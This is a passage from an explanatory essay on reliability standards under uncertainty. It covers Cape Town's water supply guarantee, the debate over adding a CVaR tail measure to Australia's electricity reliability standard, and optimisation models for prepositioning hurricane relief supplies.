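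The absence of a step change is weak evidence against a decline. In the example, a standard statistical test would need about 14 years of data to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the mean from 150 to 140. Cape Town has had eight winters since the end of 2018, when the city thought it was too early to say whether rainfall had shifted. The median projection is also for a gradual decline, which could be well under way without a step change.

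Affordability is a better reason. Residents have to pay for any reserve capacity, and money spent on desalination can't go to fixing the old pipes and treatment works that also threaten the supply. But the cost of preparing for a dry climate doesn't affect how likely that climate is. It is a reason to promise less, and the city could do that just as well by lowering the stated probability, where residents would notice the change.

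The city's 2026 outlook compares supply with demand under three sets of assumptions. With 1-in-200-year assurance and the 90th-percentile climate, even the low forecast of demand exceeds supply. With the median climate, the two are roughly in balance, though a gap may open later. With 1-in-50-year assurance, there is enough water throughout the planning period if the new schemes are completed on time and demand follows the low forecast, which assumes much slower growth than last year's 5%.

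## Electricity in Australia: a limit on average shortfall, and the case for a tail measure

The standard for Australia's main electricity market, the National Electricity Market, caps how much energy customers go without on average, whereas Cape Town's guarantee limits how often water may run short. The cap is the same in every region, with no separate levels for different users. Between 2022 and 2024, experts and energy companies argued over whether to give the worst years extra weight through a CVaR term. In 2026 the panel that reviews the standard recommended loosening it.

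### A cap on unserved energy

In this market the shortfall is called unserved energy. It is the electricity that customers want but don't get because there isn't enough generation, storage or transmission between regions. Write $D_t$ for a region's demand in hour $t$ and $S_t$ for the most it can supply. For each financial year, the market's rules require

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t [D_t - S_t]_+\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t D_t\big]} \le 0.002\%.$$

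Since 0.002% of a year is about 10.5 minutes, the cap allows the equivalent of one complete blackout of that length each year.

The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), which runs the grid, estimates average unserved energy by simulation. The Reliability Panel of the Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC), the market's rule-maker, describes the method in its *Review of the form of the reliability standard and administered price cap* (2024). At that time AEMO simulated about 4,000 versions of a future year, combining 13 years of recorded weather with three levels of demand and about 100 random patterns of plant breakdowns. In most versions nobody loses power, but in a few the unserved energy is far above 0.002%. The standard applies only to the forecast average, so one bad year doesn't breach it. Its purpose is to show investors how much supply the market needs, and nobody enforces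 it as a performance target.

The standard leaves out most blackouts. According to the AEMC's *2026 RSSR Draft Report* (2025), 95.2% of interruptions come from local distribution networks, for example when a tree falls on a line, and only 0.1% from a lack of supply.

A common alternative is to limit the probability of a shortage, or the expected number of hours with one. The first is a chance constraint, and the second adds up the probabilities $\mathbb{P}(D_t > S_t)$ over all hours. Neither depends on how deep the shortage is. Suppose a region will be 100 megawatts short for four hours, and its operator can use batteries to move the whole shortage into one hour. Customers still lose 400 megawatt-hours, and many more of them lose power at once, but shortage hours fall from four to one. Mancarella (2022), in *Considerations in support of the 2022 Reliability Standards and Settings Review*,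 warns that such measures may be very unsuitable for future grids and prefers measuring unserved energy, because grids that depend on weather and storage can run out of energy even with plenty of generating capacity.

### How a price cap pays for power stations

The standard works mainly through a cap on the wholesale price. Nobody orders companies to build the plants needed to meet the standard, so the cap has to be high enough to make those plants worth building. When the grid runs short and customers lose power, the price goes to the cap, which is scheduled to be $22,800 per megawatt-hour in 2022 dollars.

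A plant that runs only during shortages has to earn its yearly fixed cost $F$ in those hours. If it costs $c$ to produce a megawatt-hour, the price cap is $\bar p$ and shortages last $h$ hours a year on average, investors keep building until

$$(\bar p - c)\,h = F.$$

Suppose the fixed cost is $90,000 per megawatt and the running cost is $300 per megawatt-hour. With the scheduled cap, investors stop building when there are four hours of shortage a year. To stay within 0.002%, those shortages can average only about 4.4% of demand. If fixed costs rise by 30%, investors stop at 5.2 hours, and at the same depth unserved energy rises to 0.0026%. Getting back to four hours would take a cap of $29,550. (A real plant also earns money when prices are high but nobody is short, so these figures only show the direction.)

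Suppose customers place a value $v$ on a megawatt-hour they would otherwise lose. Replacing $\bar p$ with $v$ gives the efficient number of shortage hours, at which one more plant costs as much as the outages it prevents. This is the same balance as between the cost of heating oil and the harm from running out. So if investors need a price cap above $v$ to meet the standard, the standard is stricter than customers are willing to pay for.

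A second limit protects companies from long runs of high prices. Once the prices in a week's five-minute intervals add up to $2,325,600, the cap drops to $600 per megawatt-hour. Prices at the full cap reach that total in eight and a half hours. A plant built for very long shortages would therefore earn the full cap only at the start of them.

### The case for counting bad years more heavily

Mancarella, an engineer at the University of Melbourne, advised the AEMC during its 2022 review of the standard. In a grid that runs on coal and gas, plants break down more or less independently, and available capacity roughly follows a bell curve. Planners who know the average shortage in such a grid therefore also have a good idea of how bad the severe shortages would be.

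Wind and solar power weaken that link. A single weather system can cut wind across a whole region and, if it brings cold, raise demand at the same time. Batteries help for a few hours, but their charge depends on the weather of the previous days. As a result, two grids with the same average unserved energy can have very different worst years.

Mancarella therefore proposed a standard that mixes the average with a CVaR. If $U$ is the share of a year's demand that goes unserved, $w$ is a weight between 0 and 1, and the tail is the worst 5% of years, it would read

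$$(1-w)\,\mathbb{E}[U] + w\,\text{CVaR}_{95\%}(U) \le b.$$

Choosing $w$ means judging how much worse it is to lose power in a bad year. CVaR averages over only the worst twentieth of years, so a megawatt-hour lost in one of them counts $(1-w) + w/0.05$ times in the total, and a megawatt-hour lost in any other year counts $1-w$ times. With $w = 10\%$, those multipliers are 2.9 and 0.9, so even a weight this small makes energy lost in the worst years count more than three times as much as energy lost in the others.

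Suppose one grid loses 0.002% of its energy every year, while another loses nothing in 19 years out of 20 and 0.04% in the twentieth. Both average 0.002%, so both meet the present standard. With $w = 10\%$, the mixed measure is still 0.002% for the steady grid, but 0.0058% for the other.

Mancarella didn't think a new formula would be enough. Investors and customers may fear rare disasters to different degrees, and a tail measure is hard to translate into a price, so the market might not provide the protection by itself. Mancarella suggested strategic reserves or government-backed investment as a kind of insurance alongside the market.

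### The case against

The Australian Energy Council, an industry body, commissioned a reply from the consultancy Endgame Economics, *Form of the Reliability Standard*. In it, Esplin, Liu and Vumbaca (2023) point out that the average already includes rare disasters, in proportion to their probability. A change in the pattern of shortages doesn't by itself justify giving these disasters more weight. That would be justified only if customers valued each lost kilowatt-hour more highly when the loss is large.

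The evidence they found suggests the opposite. In the Australian Energy Regulator's survey of what customers would pay to avoid outages, the value per kilowatt-hour falls as an outage gets longer, so a three-hour cut is less than three times as bad as a one-hour cut. Studies from other countries show a similar decline, and the little evidence on repeated outages suggests that people adapt to them. In 2019 the Brattle Group, another consultancy, looked for signs that customers were especially averse to rare, severe outages and found none.

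Esplin and colleagues add that customers have already paid for excessive reliability standards for local lines. Australia's competition regulator found that these standards drove up network costs, which were the largest source of the rise in electricity bills between 2007–08 and 2017–18.

The survey is good evidence about ordinary outages but much weaker evidence about the ones in dispute. The AEMC acknowledges that the survey doesn't cover extreme, rare or repeated outages, and the regulator planned separate work on prolonged and widespread ones. A household that imagines losing its own power for three hours may assume that shops, phones and traffic lights still work, but many of them may not in a deep regional shortage.

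### Taking turns without power

Esplin and colleagues' best argument is about what happens to customers during a shortage. AEMO first uses its emergency reserves. If those run out, the market rations electricity by rotational load shedding. AEMO directs the network companies to reduce demand by a certain amount, and they switch off one block of customers, restore it after a limited time and switch off the next.

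If a shortage takes a share $s$ of demand for $T$ hours and each turn lasts $\tau$ hours, the number of rounds is

$$\frac{sT}{\tau}.$$

If customers lose power in one-hour turns, a 10% shortage lasting six hours cuts off three-fifths of them for an hour each and doesn't affect the rest. A 20% shortage lasting 14 hours cuts off four-fifths of customers three times and the rest twice.

A disaster for the region can therefore be a series of short interruptions for each household. Esplin and colleagues conclude that a CVaR of regional unserved energy measures the wrong thing, because the harm depends on how the network companies divide the shortfall among customers. A CVaR of each customer's interruptions would avoid that problem, but choosing its level would require very detailed knowledge of customers' preferences.

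Their survey evidence is hard to reconcile with rotation, though. Suppose a one-hour cut costs a household $10 and a three-hour cut costs $24, and 100 of 300 households must be off at any time during a three-hour shortage. If the households take turns, each loses one hour and the total harm is $3,000. If the same 100 stay off throughout, the total is $2,400. Minimising the total would mean abandoning rotation, yet the networks rotate to spread the impact. Evidently fairness also matters, which a sum of customers' losses doesn't include.

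These ways of sharing a shortage can all produce the same average shortfall. Each pattern below amounts to exactly 0.002% of demand if every household uses electricity at a constant rate.

| When shortages occur | Who loses power | Time lost by each of them in such a year | CVaR, worst 5% of years (share of annual demand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year | Everyone | 10.5 minutes | 0.002% |
| One year in 10 | Half of households | 3.5 hours | 0.02% |
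| One year in 10 | One household in 10 | 17.5 hours | 0.02% |
| One year in 100 | Everyone | 17.5 hours | 0.04% |

The tail measure distinguishes the steady grid from the ones with bad years. But it has the same value in the second and third rows, although a cut of three and a half hours is mostly an inconvenience and one of 17.5 hours in winter can be dangerous. The standard would need a limit for each household to distinguish these two cases, just as the village council needed one when it had to choose between small rations for all and full rations for some.

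Real rotation is somewhere between these patterns. If the networks exempt customers who use 40% of the power, the other customers absorb the whole shortage, and a regional cut of 10% becomes a cut of almost 17% for them. Some neighbourhoods with rooftop solar also generate more power than they use by day, so disconnecting them makes the shortage worse. The Reliability Panel accepts in the AEMC's *2026 Reliability Standard and Settings Review* (2026) that the impacts of load shedding are "unevenly distributed across customer groups", but the standard has no term for this.

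### Ninety-four years of weather

To find out whether a tail measure was needed, the Reliability Panel simulated the grid of the late 2030s, when most coal plants are expected to be closed. It used 94 years of weather data, 83 from a Griffith University dataset and 11 from AEMO. A grid built to plan would rarely run short, so the panel removed some plants until its model only just met the standard and produced enough shortages to study. It also simulated the grid with all the planned plants.

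For the same average shortfall, shortages became less frequent but longer or deeper. They moved from summer to winter, and weather replaced plant breakdowns as the main cause. Typically, batteries are only partly charged after a cloudy day, they run out during a windless night, and the shortage lasts until demand drops or the sun comes up.

Even so, most shortages were moderate. In the reduced grid, 96% of them lasted under six hours and left less than 20% of demand unmet. The longest lasted just under 14 hours there and 21 hours in the full grid, in Queensland, so the AEMC review reports no events longer than a day. The panel treated shortages less than 16 hours apart as one event but counted only the hours in which customers were short, so a 14-hour event could consist of cuts on several successive nights.

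The panel also estimated how often customers would lose power more than once in the same event. This happened in 17 of 959 events (under 2%), all in June, and one reached a fourth round of outages. These events probably accounted for a larger share of the energy lost, because only a long or deep shortage needs a second round.

Besides the existing standard, the panel considered four options, which between them cover most of the formulations in the opening section:

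| Option | Type of guarantee | The panel's main objections |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the probabilities of large shortages, then take the average | Average with extra weight on the tail | No clear definition of "large" and no agreed weight |
| Mix the average with a CVaR | Average plus CVaR | Hard to explain, less stable, needs new data on preferences |
| Also limit the probability of a defined severe event | Chance constraint | May have no effect in some years, so hard to turn into a price cap |
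| Limit unserved energy when the one or two largest units fail | Worst case within a set | Needs heavy modelling, hard to explain |

The panel agreed that some of these measures would deal with rare, large shortages better than the average does, but gave that advantage little weight because it had found few such shortages. Its concern about stability is reasonable, since the worst 5% of 94 years is fewer than five years, and the worst 5% of AEMO's 13 weather years is less than one.

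In June 2024 the panel kept the limit on average shortfall, which 11 of the 12 submissions on its draft had supported. Ten of those 11 came from energy companies and their industry body, so the count mainly reflects the industry's views rather than its customers'. The Public Interest Advocacy Centre, a consumer advocate, also strongly supported the decision.

AEMO dissented. It accepted that the modelling showed no immediate problem, but expected the results for individual years to move further from the average over time. It preferred a standard expressed as the frequency, depth and duration of shortages. The panel replied that AEMO could already publish those numbers, and that three separate limits would rule out trade-offs customers might like, such as fewer but longer outages. Publishing the numbers would address AEMO's complaint that people can't picture an average, but it wouldn't change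 what investors build, because the price cap would still depend on the average.

### Shortages rarer than one year in 100

The panel set aside the most extreme shortages in its results because it considered events rarer than about one year in 100 too rare for any reliability standard. This reasoning is convincing for price caps. Suppose an extra plant would run for ten hours once a century, or six minutes a year on average. With a fixed cost of $90,000 per megawatt a year, it would have to earn about $900,000 per megawatt-hour. That is roughly 40 times the scheduled cap and more than most customers would want to pay, and few investors would wait a century to earn it.

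A standard can still cover such events. South Africa supplies water to its power stations with a 1-in-200-year assurance, and Cape Town has planned for the same level. The Reliability Panel's *Rule Change Request to amend the reliability standard* (2026) lists three uses of Australia's electricity standard besides setting prices: forecasting whether the grid will have enough supply, assessing new transmission lines, and deciding how much emergency reserve AEMO buys. A reserve can include factories that agree to stop work when asked, which may cost far less than a power station that almost never runs. In 2024 AEMO could already buy some reserves against a stricter limit of 0.0006%. The market has therefore used one number for prices and another for reserves, and a tail measure could have guided the reserves without changing the price cap.

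The existing standard gives these events very little weight. A one-in-100-year shortage of 10% of average demand lasting almost nine hours adds only 0.0001% to the average shortfall, or a twentieth of the cap. The panel used a twentieth of the cap as its threshold for an event that matters to the standard. In its modelling, the panel found some shortages in Victoria that were rarer than one year in 100 and below that threshold.

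It is also hard to know which events are that rare. If years are independent, there is a 39% chance that 94 of them contain no one-in-100-year event. The panel resampled its results to create 100,000 synthetic years, which smooths the probability estimates but adds no weather that was missing from the original 94 years. People could still plausibly live through a one-in-100-year event, since the chance of at least one in 30 years is 26%.

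The probabilities also depend on companies finishing the new grid on time, as the panel's model assumed they would. Hannam (2026), in *New renewables and batteries improve grid reliability outlook*, reported in August that AEMO saw no threat to reliability until the next decade, provided new projects arrived on schedule. On 30 November, Hannam (2026), in *Memo to Victoria*, reported that AEMO had revised its outlook after a delay to the Snowy hydro project, and that New South Wales and Victoria now needed new transmission on time to avoid possible winter blackouts. A late project raises the risk in every kind of weather until it is finished, and modelling more weather years would not reveal that.

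### A looser cap

In April 2026 the Reliability Panel recommended raising the limit from 0.002% to 0.003% for the four years from July 2028. This would raise the average allowance from about 10 minutes a year to 16. The panel described the change as moving from three to five hours of load shedding for half the population once every ten years. Three hours for half the population once in ten years averages nine minutes a year across everyone, which is roughly the old allowance. But in this illustration the other half lose no power. If the same load shedding were shared equally, each person would lose power for an hour and a half.

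Customers now value reliability 18% less on average, according to the AEMC, and new gas plants cost more. Both changes raise the efficient number of shortage hours. If 0.002% was the right level before and the depth of shortages stays the same, the fall in value alone would raise it to about 0.0024%. In the panel's model, the combined cost of power stations and outages was lowest at around 0.0035%. The panel stopped at 0.003% because the inputs were uncertain and investors wanted stable rules.

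The surveyed value can fall even if blackouts are as harmful as before. People may have less money to spare, and the panel refers to the high cost of living. In its 2022 review, the panel also weighted the values by electricity use, which gives a large customer more influence over the average than a small one.

Keeping the old limit would have required a much higher price cap, above what customers say reliability is worth to them. The panel therefore kept the scheduled price cap and changed the standard to fit it. Customers save money only compared with the increase they would otherwise have faced. The panel expects them to notice no difference from day to day, because the market has usually done better than its standard and should continue to do so into the 2030s.

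Consumer groups mostly agreed with this direction. In its *Submission in response to the AEMC Reliability Panel’s 2026 Reliability Standard* (2026), the Justice and Equity Centre (JEC), an advocacy group, supported a looser standard so that households pay as little as possible for the reliability they want. The JEC's earlier *Submission to AEMC’s Reliability Panel in response to the 2026 Reliability Standard* had also asked for lower price settings, which the panel didn't recommend. *EUAA Submission* (Wood, 2026), from an energy users' association, called for a balance between reliability and cost and as little regulatory uncertainty as possible.

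The recommendation takes effect only if the AEMC changes the market's rules. The panel sent the AEMC a request on 23 April 2026 and asked for a fast-track process because the panel had already consulted the public twice. In early June the AEMC still listed the request as pending and had not begun to consider it. The change was not among the rules completed in July, according to Allens' *National Electricity and Gas Rules Update July 2026* (2026).

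## Hurricane relief stocks: protecting many places at once

During a power shortage, network companies can move the outage from one suburb to the next every hour. Water and food are harder to move after a hurricane, because the storm that creates the need also floods roads and destroys supplies. A relief agency has to choose and stock its depots before it knows where the storm will land. Afterwards, it can ship only the surviving supplies, and only on open roads.

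Many studies of this problem use a case that Rawls and Turnquist published in 2010. It covers 30 places in the southeastern United States, 55 road links between them, and 51 storm scenarios based on past hurricanes. The agency stocks water, ready-to-eat meals and medical kits in small, medium or large depots.

For each good, let $r_i$ be the stock in place $i$, $\gamma_i^s$ the share of it that survives storm $s$, and $d_i^s$ the need there. Shipping then has to satisfy

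$$\gamma_i^s r_i + \text{shipped in} - \text{shipped out} - d_i^s = \text{surplus} - w_i^s,$$

where $w_i^s$ is the unmet demand. Road capacity limits the shipments and can fall to zero.

### A price on unmet demand

Rawls and Turnquist's model has no required minimum. It minimises the cost of depots and stock plus the average later cost of shipping, disposing of leftovers, and penalties for unmet demand. They set the penalty at ten times the purchase price, so failing to deliver 1,000 meals, which cost $5,420 to buy, counts as a loss of $54,200.

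In *Two-Stage Stochastic Programming Involving CVaR with an Application to Disaster Management*, Noyan solved the same case with penalties of five and ten times the purchase price, then added the CVaR of cost with a weight $\lambda$. The table shows the results when the CVaR covers the worst 30% of outcomes. Dividing the average penalty by its multiple, five or ten, gives the average unmet demand at purchase prices. A shortage means at least one place lacks some of the good.

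| Penalty | $\lambda$ | Depots and stock ($m) | Average unmet demand ($m) | Chance of water shortage | Chance of food shortage | Chance of kit shortage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 0 | 16.0 | 7.7 | 28.6% | 23.5% | 36.3% |
| 5 times | 1 | 29.2 | 5.7 | 21.3% | 9.8% | 46.5% |
| 10 times | 0 | 28.8 | 5.7 | 9.3% | 12.0% | 21.5% |
| 10 times | 1 | 70.7 | 2.6 | 20.5% | 7.4% | 19.9% |

The heating oil rule, cost divided by harm, gives a rough check on the rows without CVaR. It puts the best probability of a shortage at 20% for the lower penalty and 10% for the higher one. Most of the figures in those rows are somewhat higher, as expected when storms destroy part of the stock and the agency must pay to dispose of leftovers.

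Shipping costs so little compared with the penalty for a missing meal that distance rarely stops the agency from shipping. But the penalty is the same everywhere, so when there isn't enough for all, the cheapest plan sends supplies where shipping costs least, and the people at the end of the longest route go without.

### Adding the CVaR of cost

Noyan's risk-averse version minimises

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{cost}] + \lambda\,\text{CVaR}(\text{cost}).$$

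The CVaR term gives extra weight to losses in the worst outcomes, as in Mancarella's proposal for Australia. With $\lambda = 1$, a dollar lost counts 4.3 times in the worst 30% of outcomes and once in the others. A dollar spent on stock counts twice, because the agency spends it whatever happens. Relative to the cost of stock, shortages therefore matter about twice as much as before in the worst storms and half as much in milder ones.

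At the higher penalty, this raises the stock of meals from 3.6 million to 9.4 million and the stock of water from 9.0 million to 17.7 million gallons. Average unmet demand falls by 55%. The total average cost, including penalties, rises by 21%, but the average cost in the worst 30% of outcomes falls by 25%.

Although the agency stores almost twice as much water, the chance of a water shortage more than doubles, from 9.3% to 20.5%. Noyan points out that the model minimises the cost of shortages, not their probability. A plan can therefore prevent a few huge shortages but allow more small ones. The change in weights probably contributes, since it gives the agency a reason to put stock where the worst storms strike, even if that leaves some places short in ordinary storms.

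Doubling the penalty may be a simpler alternative to adding the CVaR term at the lower penalty. The middle two rows of the table show that the two plans cost about the same and leave the same average unmet demand. Doubling the penalty also makes shortages of water and kits less than half as likely, though food shortages are slightly more common. The CVaR plan presumably does better in the worst storms, but an agency that mainly wants fewer shortages could just raise the penalty.

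A small weight on the tail can reduce the tail cost almost as much as a very large one. When the CVaR covers only the worst 10% of outcomes and the penalty is ten times the price, $\lambda = 0.1$ cuts the tail cost by 40% and raises the average cost by 16%. Increasing $\lambda$ to 1,000 cuts the tail cost by only two more percentage points but raises the average cost to 29% above its original level.

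### When the storm probabilities are wrong

All of these plans take the probabilities of the 51 scenarios as given. Shehadeh and Tucker (2020), in *Stochastic Optimization Models for Location and Inventory Prepositioning of Disaster Relief Supplies*, asked what happens if those probabilities are wrong. They used the same 30 places but planned for a whole season, in which ten coastal places are at risk. They also let the agency buy limited extra supplies after a storm at twice the usual price, and set the penalty for unmet demand at four times the price. Their costs therefore can't be compared with Noyan's.

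Their stochastic plan minimises average cost under one assumed distribution. Their distributionally robust plan minimises the highest average cost over all distributions with given means and ranges. Intermediate plans mix the two:

$$\text{depots and stock} + (1-\theta)\sup_{P\in\mathcal{F}}\mathbb{E}_P[Q] + \theta\,\mathbb{E}[Q],$$

where $Q$ is the cost after the storms. With $\theta = 1$ this is the stochastic plan, and with $\theta = 0$ the robust one.

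The next table is for a season with four minor and two major storms. Each plan was tested on 10,000 simulated seasons from the assumed distribution and 10,000 from a different one, in which needs were spread evenly over a range widened by 25%. Unmet demand is again valued at purchase prices.

| Plan | Depots | Meals stored (millions) | Average total cost ($m) | Unmet demand, assumed distribution ($ thousand) | Unmet demand, different distribution ($ thousand) |
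|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | 5 | 8.8 | 105 | 507 | 8,648 |
| $\theta = 0.7$ | 8 | 10.2 | 116 | 137 | 2,620 |
| $\theta = 0.5$ | 9 | 13.0 | 134 | 64 | 813 |
| $\theta = 0.3$ | 9 | 19.2 | 180 | 9 | 255 |
| Robust | 10 | 18.7 | 183 | 20 | 0.6 |

If the assumed distribution is right, the robust plan costs 74% more than the stochastic one. Excluding penalties, the agency spends about $80 million more to deliver an extra $0.5 million worth of supplies. The plan with $\theta = 0.7$ achieves three-quarters of that improvement for about 15% of the extra money.

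If the distribution is wrong, the stochastic plan leaves 17 times as much demand unmet as when the distribution is right, while the robust plan leaves almost none. Shehadeh and Tucker report that the robust plan and the plan with $\theta = 0.3$ also have lower total costs than the stochastic plan when the distribution is wrong.

This test probably makes the robust plan look better than it is. The range of possible needs runs from the 20th to the 80th percentile of the simulated data, so one simulated need in five is above the range that the plan guards against. Under the assumed lognormal distribution, a need that arises one time in 100 is about twice the top of the range. The alternative distribution has no such tail, which may be why the robust plan left 31 times as much demand unmet under the assumed distribution as under the alternative.

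Much of the robust plan's cost comes from leftover supplies. About $49 million of supplies go unused in an average season, and the model adds their full purchase price again as a holding cost. If the agency could keep water and meals for the following year, the robust plan would cost less than the table shows.

The plans also differ in which coast they protect. For a quieter season with two minor storms and one major storm, the stochastic plan opens only two medium-sized depots, in Jacksonville and Orlando, so people in Texas would depend on supplies from Florida. The robust plan opens seven depots, from Houston to Key West.

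### Enough for every place at once

With a price on shortages, an agency can always decide that some of them are worth accepting. A joint chance constraint instead sets the probability that no place goes short:

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{some shipping plan meets every place's need}) \ge 1-\varepsilon.$$

Hong, Lejeune and Noyan applied this constraint to hurricane relief in 2015, calling the required probability network-wide reliability. Elçi and Noyan (2018), in *A chance-constrained two-stage stochastic programming model for humanitarian relief network design*, combined it with the CVaR of cost, so their model requires a set reliability and also favors plans that cost less in the worst storms.

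Shu, Song and colleagues, in *Humanitarian Relief Network Design*, turned the problem round. They fixed the budget and looked for the highest reliability it could buy, using Typhoon Rammasun, which struck China in 2014, as their case. A depot can serve only the places within its rescue radius. They proved that, once the agency has decided which depots serve which places, the joint constraint is equivalent to

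$$\mathbb{P}\Big(\sum_{j\in S} D_j \le \sum_{i\in\Gamma(S)} I_i \ \text{ for every group of places } S\Big) \ge 1-\varepsilon.$$

Here $D_j$ is the need in place $j$, $I_i$ is the stock in depot $i$, and $\Gamma(S)$ is the set of depots that serve at least one place in the group $S$. Each group must have enough stock within reach. Checking each place separately is not enough, because two towns may rely on the same depot.

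Thirty places can form more than a billion groups, so Shu and colleagues solve an approximation. They reserve a fixed stock for each place and use the Bonferroni shortcut with the same risk for every place. The approximation is safe, but a depot can no longer send one town's unused supplies to another.

Protecting every place at once can be expensive. Suppose 30 places have independent, normally distributed needs with mean 100 and standard deviation 30, and the agency wants a 90% chance of meeting all of them. With separate reserves, each place has to be 99.67% reliable, which takes 5,442 units in total. If one depot could reach everyone, 3,211 would be enough. The gap would be smaller if needs rose together, but a hurricane usually hits some places and spares others, which is when sharing helps most.

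### The storms that the plan leaves out

The cheapest plan under a joint constraint leaves out the storms that would cost the most to prepare for, just as Standard Oil's cheapest plan would have left out the coldest winters. When a plan covers many places, it can leave out the same people every time.

Suppose ten storms are equally likely. Eight each hit a different mainland town, which then needs 100 truckloads of supplies. The ninth hits all eight towns, which together need 300. The tenth hits a small island that needs 20. A safe inland depot can supply the mainland but not the island, because the harbour closes for days. The island therefore depends on its own stock, and the storm destroys 95% of it, the average loss Shehadeh and Tucker assume for a major hurricane. To have 20 truckloads left, the agency must store 400 on the island.

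| What the agency requires | Stock in inland depot | Stock on island | Who goes short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average cost, with unmet demand at 20 times the purchase price | 300 | 0 | The island |
| Each place supplied with 90% probability | 100 | 0 | The island, and the towns when all are hit |
| All places supplied with 80% probability | 100 | 0 | The island, and the towns when all are hit |
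| All places supplied with 90% probability | 300 | 0 | The island |
| Largest unmet share at most 25% on average in the worst 20% of storms | 300 | 200 | Half the island's need |
| All places supplied in every listed storm | 300 | 400 | Nobody |

With 90% joint reliability, the agency can leave out one storm. It leaves out the tenth, which hits the island, because that saves 400 truckloads, compared with 200 for the ninth. The network is then 90% reliable, but the islanders get nothing in any storm that hits them.

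Separate constraints for each place don't solve this. Nine storms out of ten miss the island, so its supply counts as 90% reliable even with no stock. The agency would have to set a reliability level for the storms that hit the island, much like the conditional probability constraint in the 1972 account of chance-constrained programming.

A penalty on unmet demand doesn't help the island either, unless it is extremely high. A truckload stored there delivers a twentieth of a truckload in one storm out of ten, so storing it is worthwhile only if the penalty per truckload of unmet demand is at least 200 times the purchase price. Adding the CVaR of the worst 10% of storms can increase the weight of the island's storm relative to stock at most tenfold, so with a penalty of 20 times the purchase price, storing a truckload there would at best break even.

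### Reliability levels that the optimiser chooses

An agency can also let the optimiser decide how reliable each place's supply should be. Elçi and colleagues make the reliability levels part of the decision. A simple version chooses supplies $x_k$ and failure probabilities $\varepsilon_k$ to minimise

$$\sum_k c_k x_k \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{P}(D_k \le x_k) \ge 1-\varepsilon_k \ \text{ and } \ \sum_k \varepsilon_k \le \Gamma,$$

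where $c_k$ is the cost of supplying one unit to place $k$ and $\Gamma$ is a total risk budget. If $\Gamma$ is less than 1, all places have enough at the same time with probability at least $1-\Gamma$. With many places this is very demanding, so Elçi and colleagues suggest that practical plans may need a budget of 1 or more, which gives up the joint guarantee.

If needs are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma_k$, allowing slightly more risk in place $k$ saves

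$$\frac{c_k\,\sigma_k}{\phi(z_k)}$$

per unit of added probability. Here $\phi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $z_k$ is the number of standard deviations of protection. The optimiser moves risk between places until this saving is the same everywhere. Places that are expensive to supply, or whose needs are hard to predict, therefore end up with less protection.

Suppose two places each have needs with mean 100 and standard deviation 15. Supplying a unit costs 1 in the first place and 5 in the second, and the risk budget is 10%. If each place has a 5% failure probability, the total cost is 748. Minimising the cost changes the failure probabilities to 1.2% in the cheaper place and 8.8% in the more expensive one, which lowers the total by 1.7%, to 735. People in the more expensive place are then about seven times as likely to go short as those in the cheaper one.

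In this example equal protection costs little, and an agency that wants it can fix the levels. Elçi and colleagues use a looser version, with a common minimum reliability for every place and a penalty for the share of each place's demand that goes unmet. Because the penalty uses shares, a village that lacks half its supplies counts as much as a town that lacks half.

The test used data from the 2011 earthquake near Van in Turkey, with settlements grouped into 30 places. The total supply was fixed at 110% of the average need, so protecting one place had to draw partly on supplies for another. The model mainly minimized travel time, weighted by the amount delivered.

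The first reductions in unmet shares added little travel time. With tight limits on depot capacity, a small penalty halved the measure of unmet shares and raised weighted travel time by 1.4%. A larger penalty cut the measure by 83% but raised travel time by 7%, and the largest cut it by 97% but raised travel time by 22%.

The minimum reliability had a less obvious cost. The ranges that Elçi and colleagues report for their strongest penalty in that comparison imply the following:

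| | Minimum of 50% | Minimum of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Places with at least 97.5% reliability | 20 | 4 at most |
| Places within one percentage point of 80% | 3 at most | 10 |
| Places with 62.5% to 75% reliability | 2 | 0 |
| Average chance that a place goes short | 8.8% at most | 12% at least |

Raising the minimum from 50% to 80% helped the two worst-served places and at most three others. But with the total supply fixed, it made shortages more likely for the average place. Whether the higher minimum is worth it depends on how much more one cares about the worst-off places than about the rest, which can't be determined by optimisation.

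### Limiting the largest unmet share

Requiring the same minimum reliability everywhere doesn't limit how large a place's shortage can be when its supply fails. Noyan, Meraklı and Küçükyavuz (2017), in *Two-stage Stochastic Programming under Multivariate Risk Constraints*, therefore measure the largest unmet share of demand in any place. In the island example, that share is 100% when the storm hits the island, however few people live there.

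They don't limit this share on its own. Let $u$ be the largest unmet share and $t$ a travel-time score, and let $\bar u$ and $\bar t$ be the same quantities under a benchmark plan. Their constraint is

$$\text{CVaR}(c_1 u + c_2 t) \le \text{CVaR}(c_1 \bar u + c_2 \bar t)$$

for all weights that add up to 1 and give travel time at least as much weight as unmet demand. For the hurricane case, their benchmark fills five large depots, in Houston, Baton Rouge, Biloxi, Atlanta and Orlando, with 27 million gallons of water.

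The constraint protects the worst-served place less than it seems to. The weight on unmet demand never exceeds one half, so a plan can leave that place worse off than the benchmark does if a better travel-time score makes up for it. That score adds up travel time multiplied by the share of need delivered, so a place that receives nothing contributes zero, and failing to deliver to a remote town improves the score. Noyan and colleagues acknowledge that dividing by the amount delivered would be ideal, but say they avoided it to keep the model linear. An agency could fix the first problem by also requiring the constraint to hold with all the weight on unmet demand.

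Their experiments, with up to 1,500 scenarios, measure how fast their algorithm finds a plan, but not how much more stock or money the equity constraint requires. In the island example, capping the largest unmet share, averaged over the worst 20% of storms, at 25% takes 200 more truckloads than 90% joint reliability, or two-thirds more stock. The extra stock provides the islanders with ten truckloads in one storm out of ten.

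An agency facing that bill would probably look for another way to help the island, such as helicopters or early evacuation. Prompting that search may be the main practical use of a limit on the worst-served place, because under most of the other rules in the table, the planner could leave the island out without noticing a problem.

### Smaller rations or fewer people

Even a good plan can leave an agency with too little, and it must then choose, like the village council, between small rations for all and full rations for some. Suppose it has 60 truckloads for two towns, one needing 40 and the other 60. Minimising the largest unmet share gives each town 60% of its need. Maximising the number of towns with full supplies means fully supplying one town and giving the other what is left, if anything. If every missing truckload carries the same penalty, these options differ only in shipping costs,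 since 40 truckloads are missing either way. Under a joint chance constraint, this storm already counts as a failure, so the constraint allows any division.

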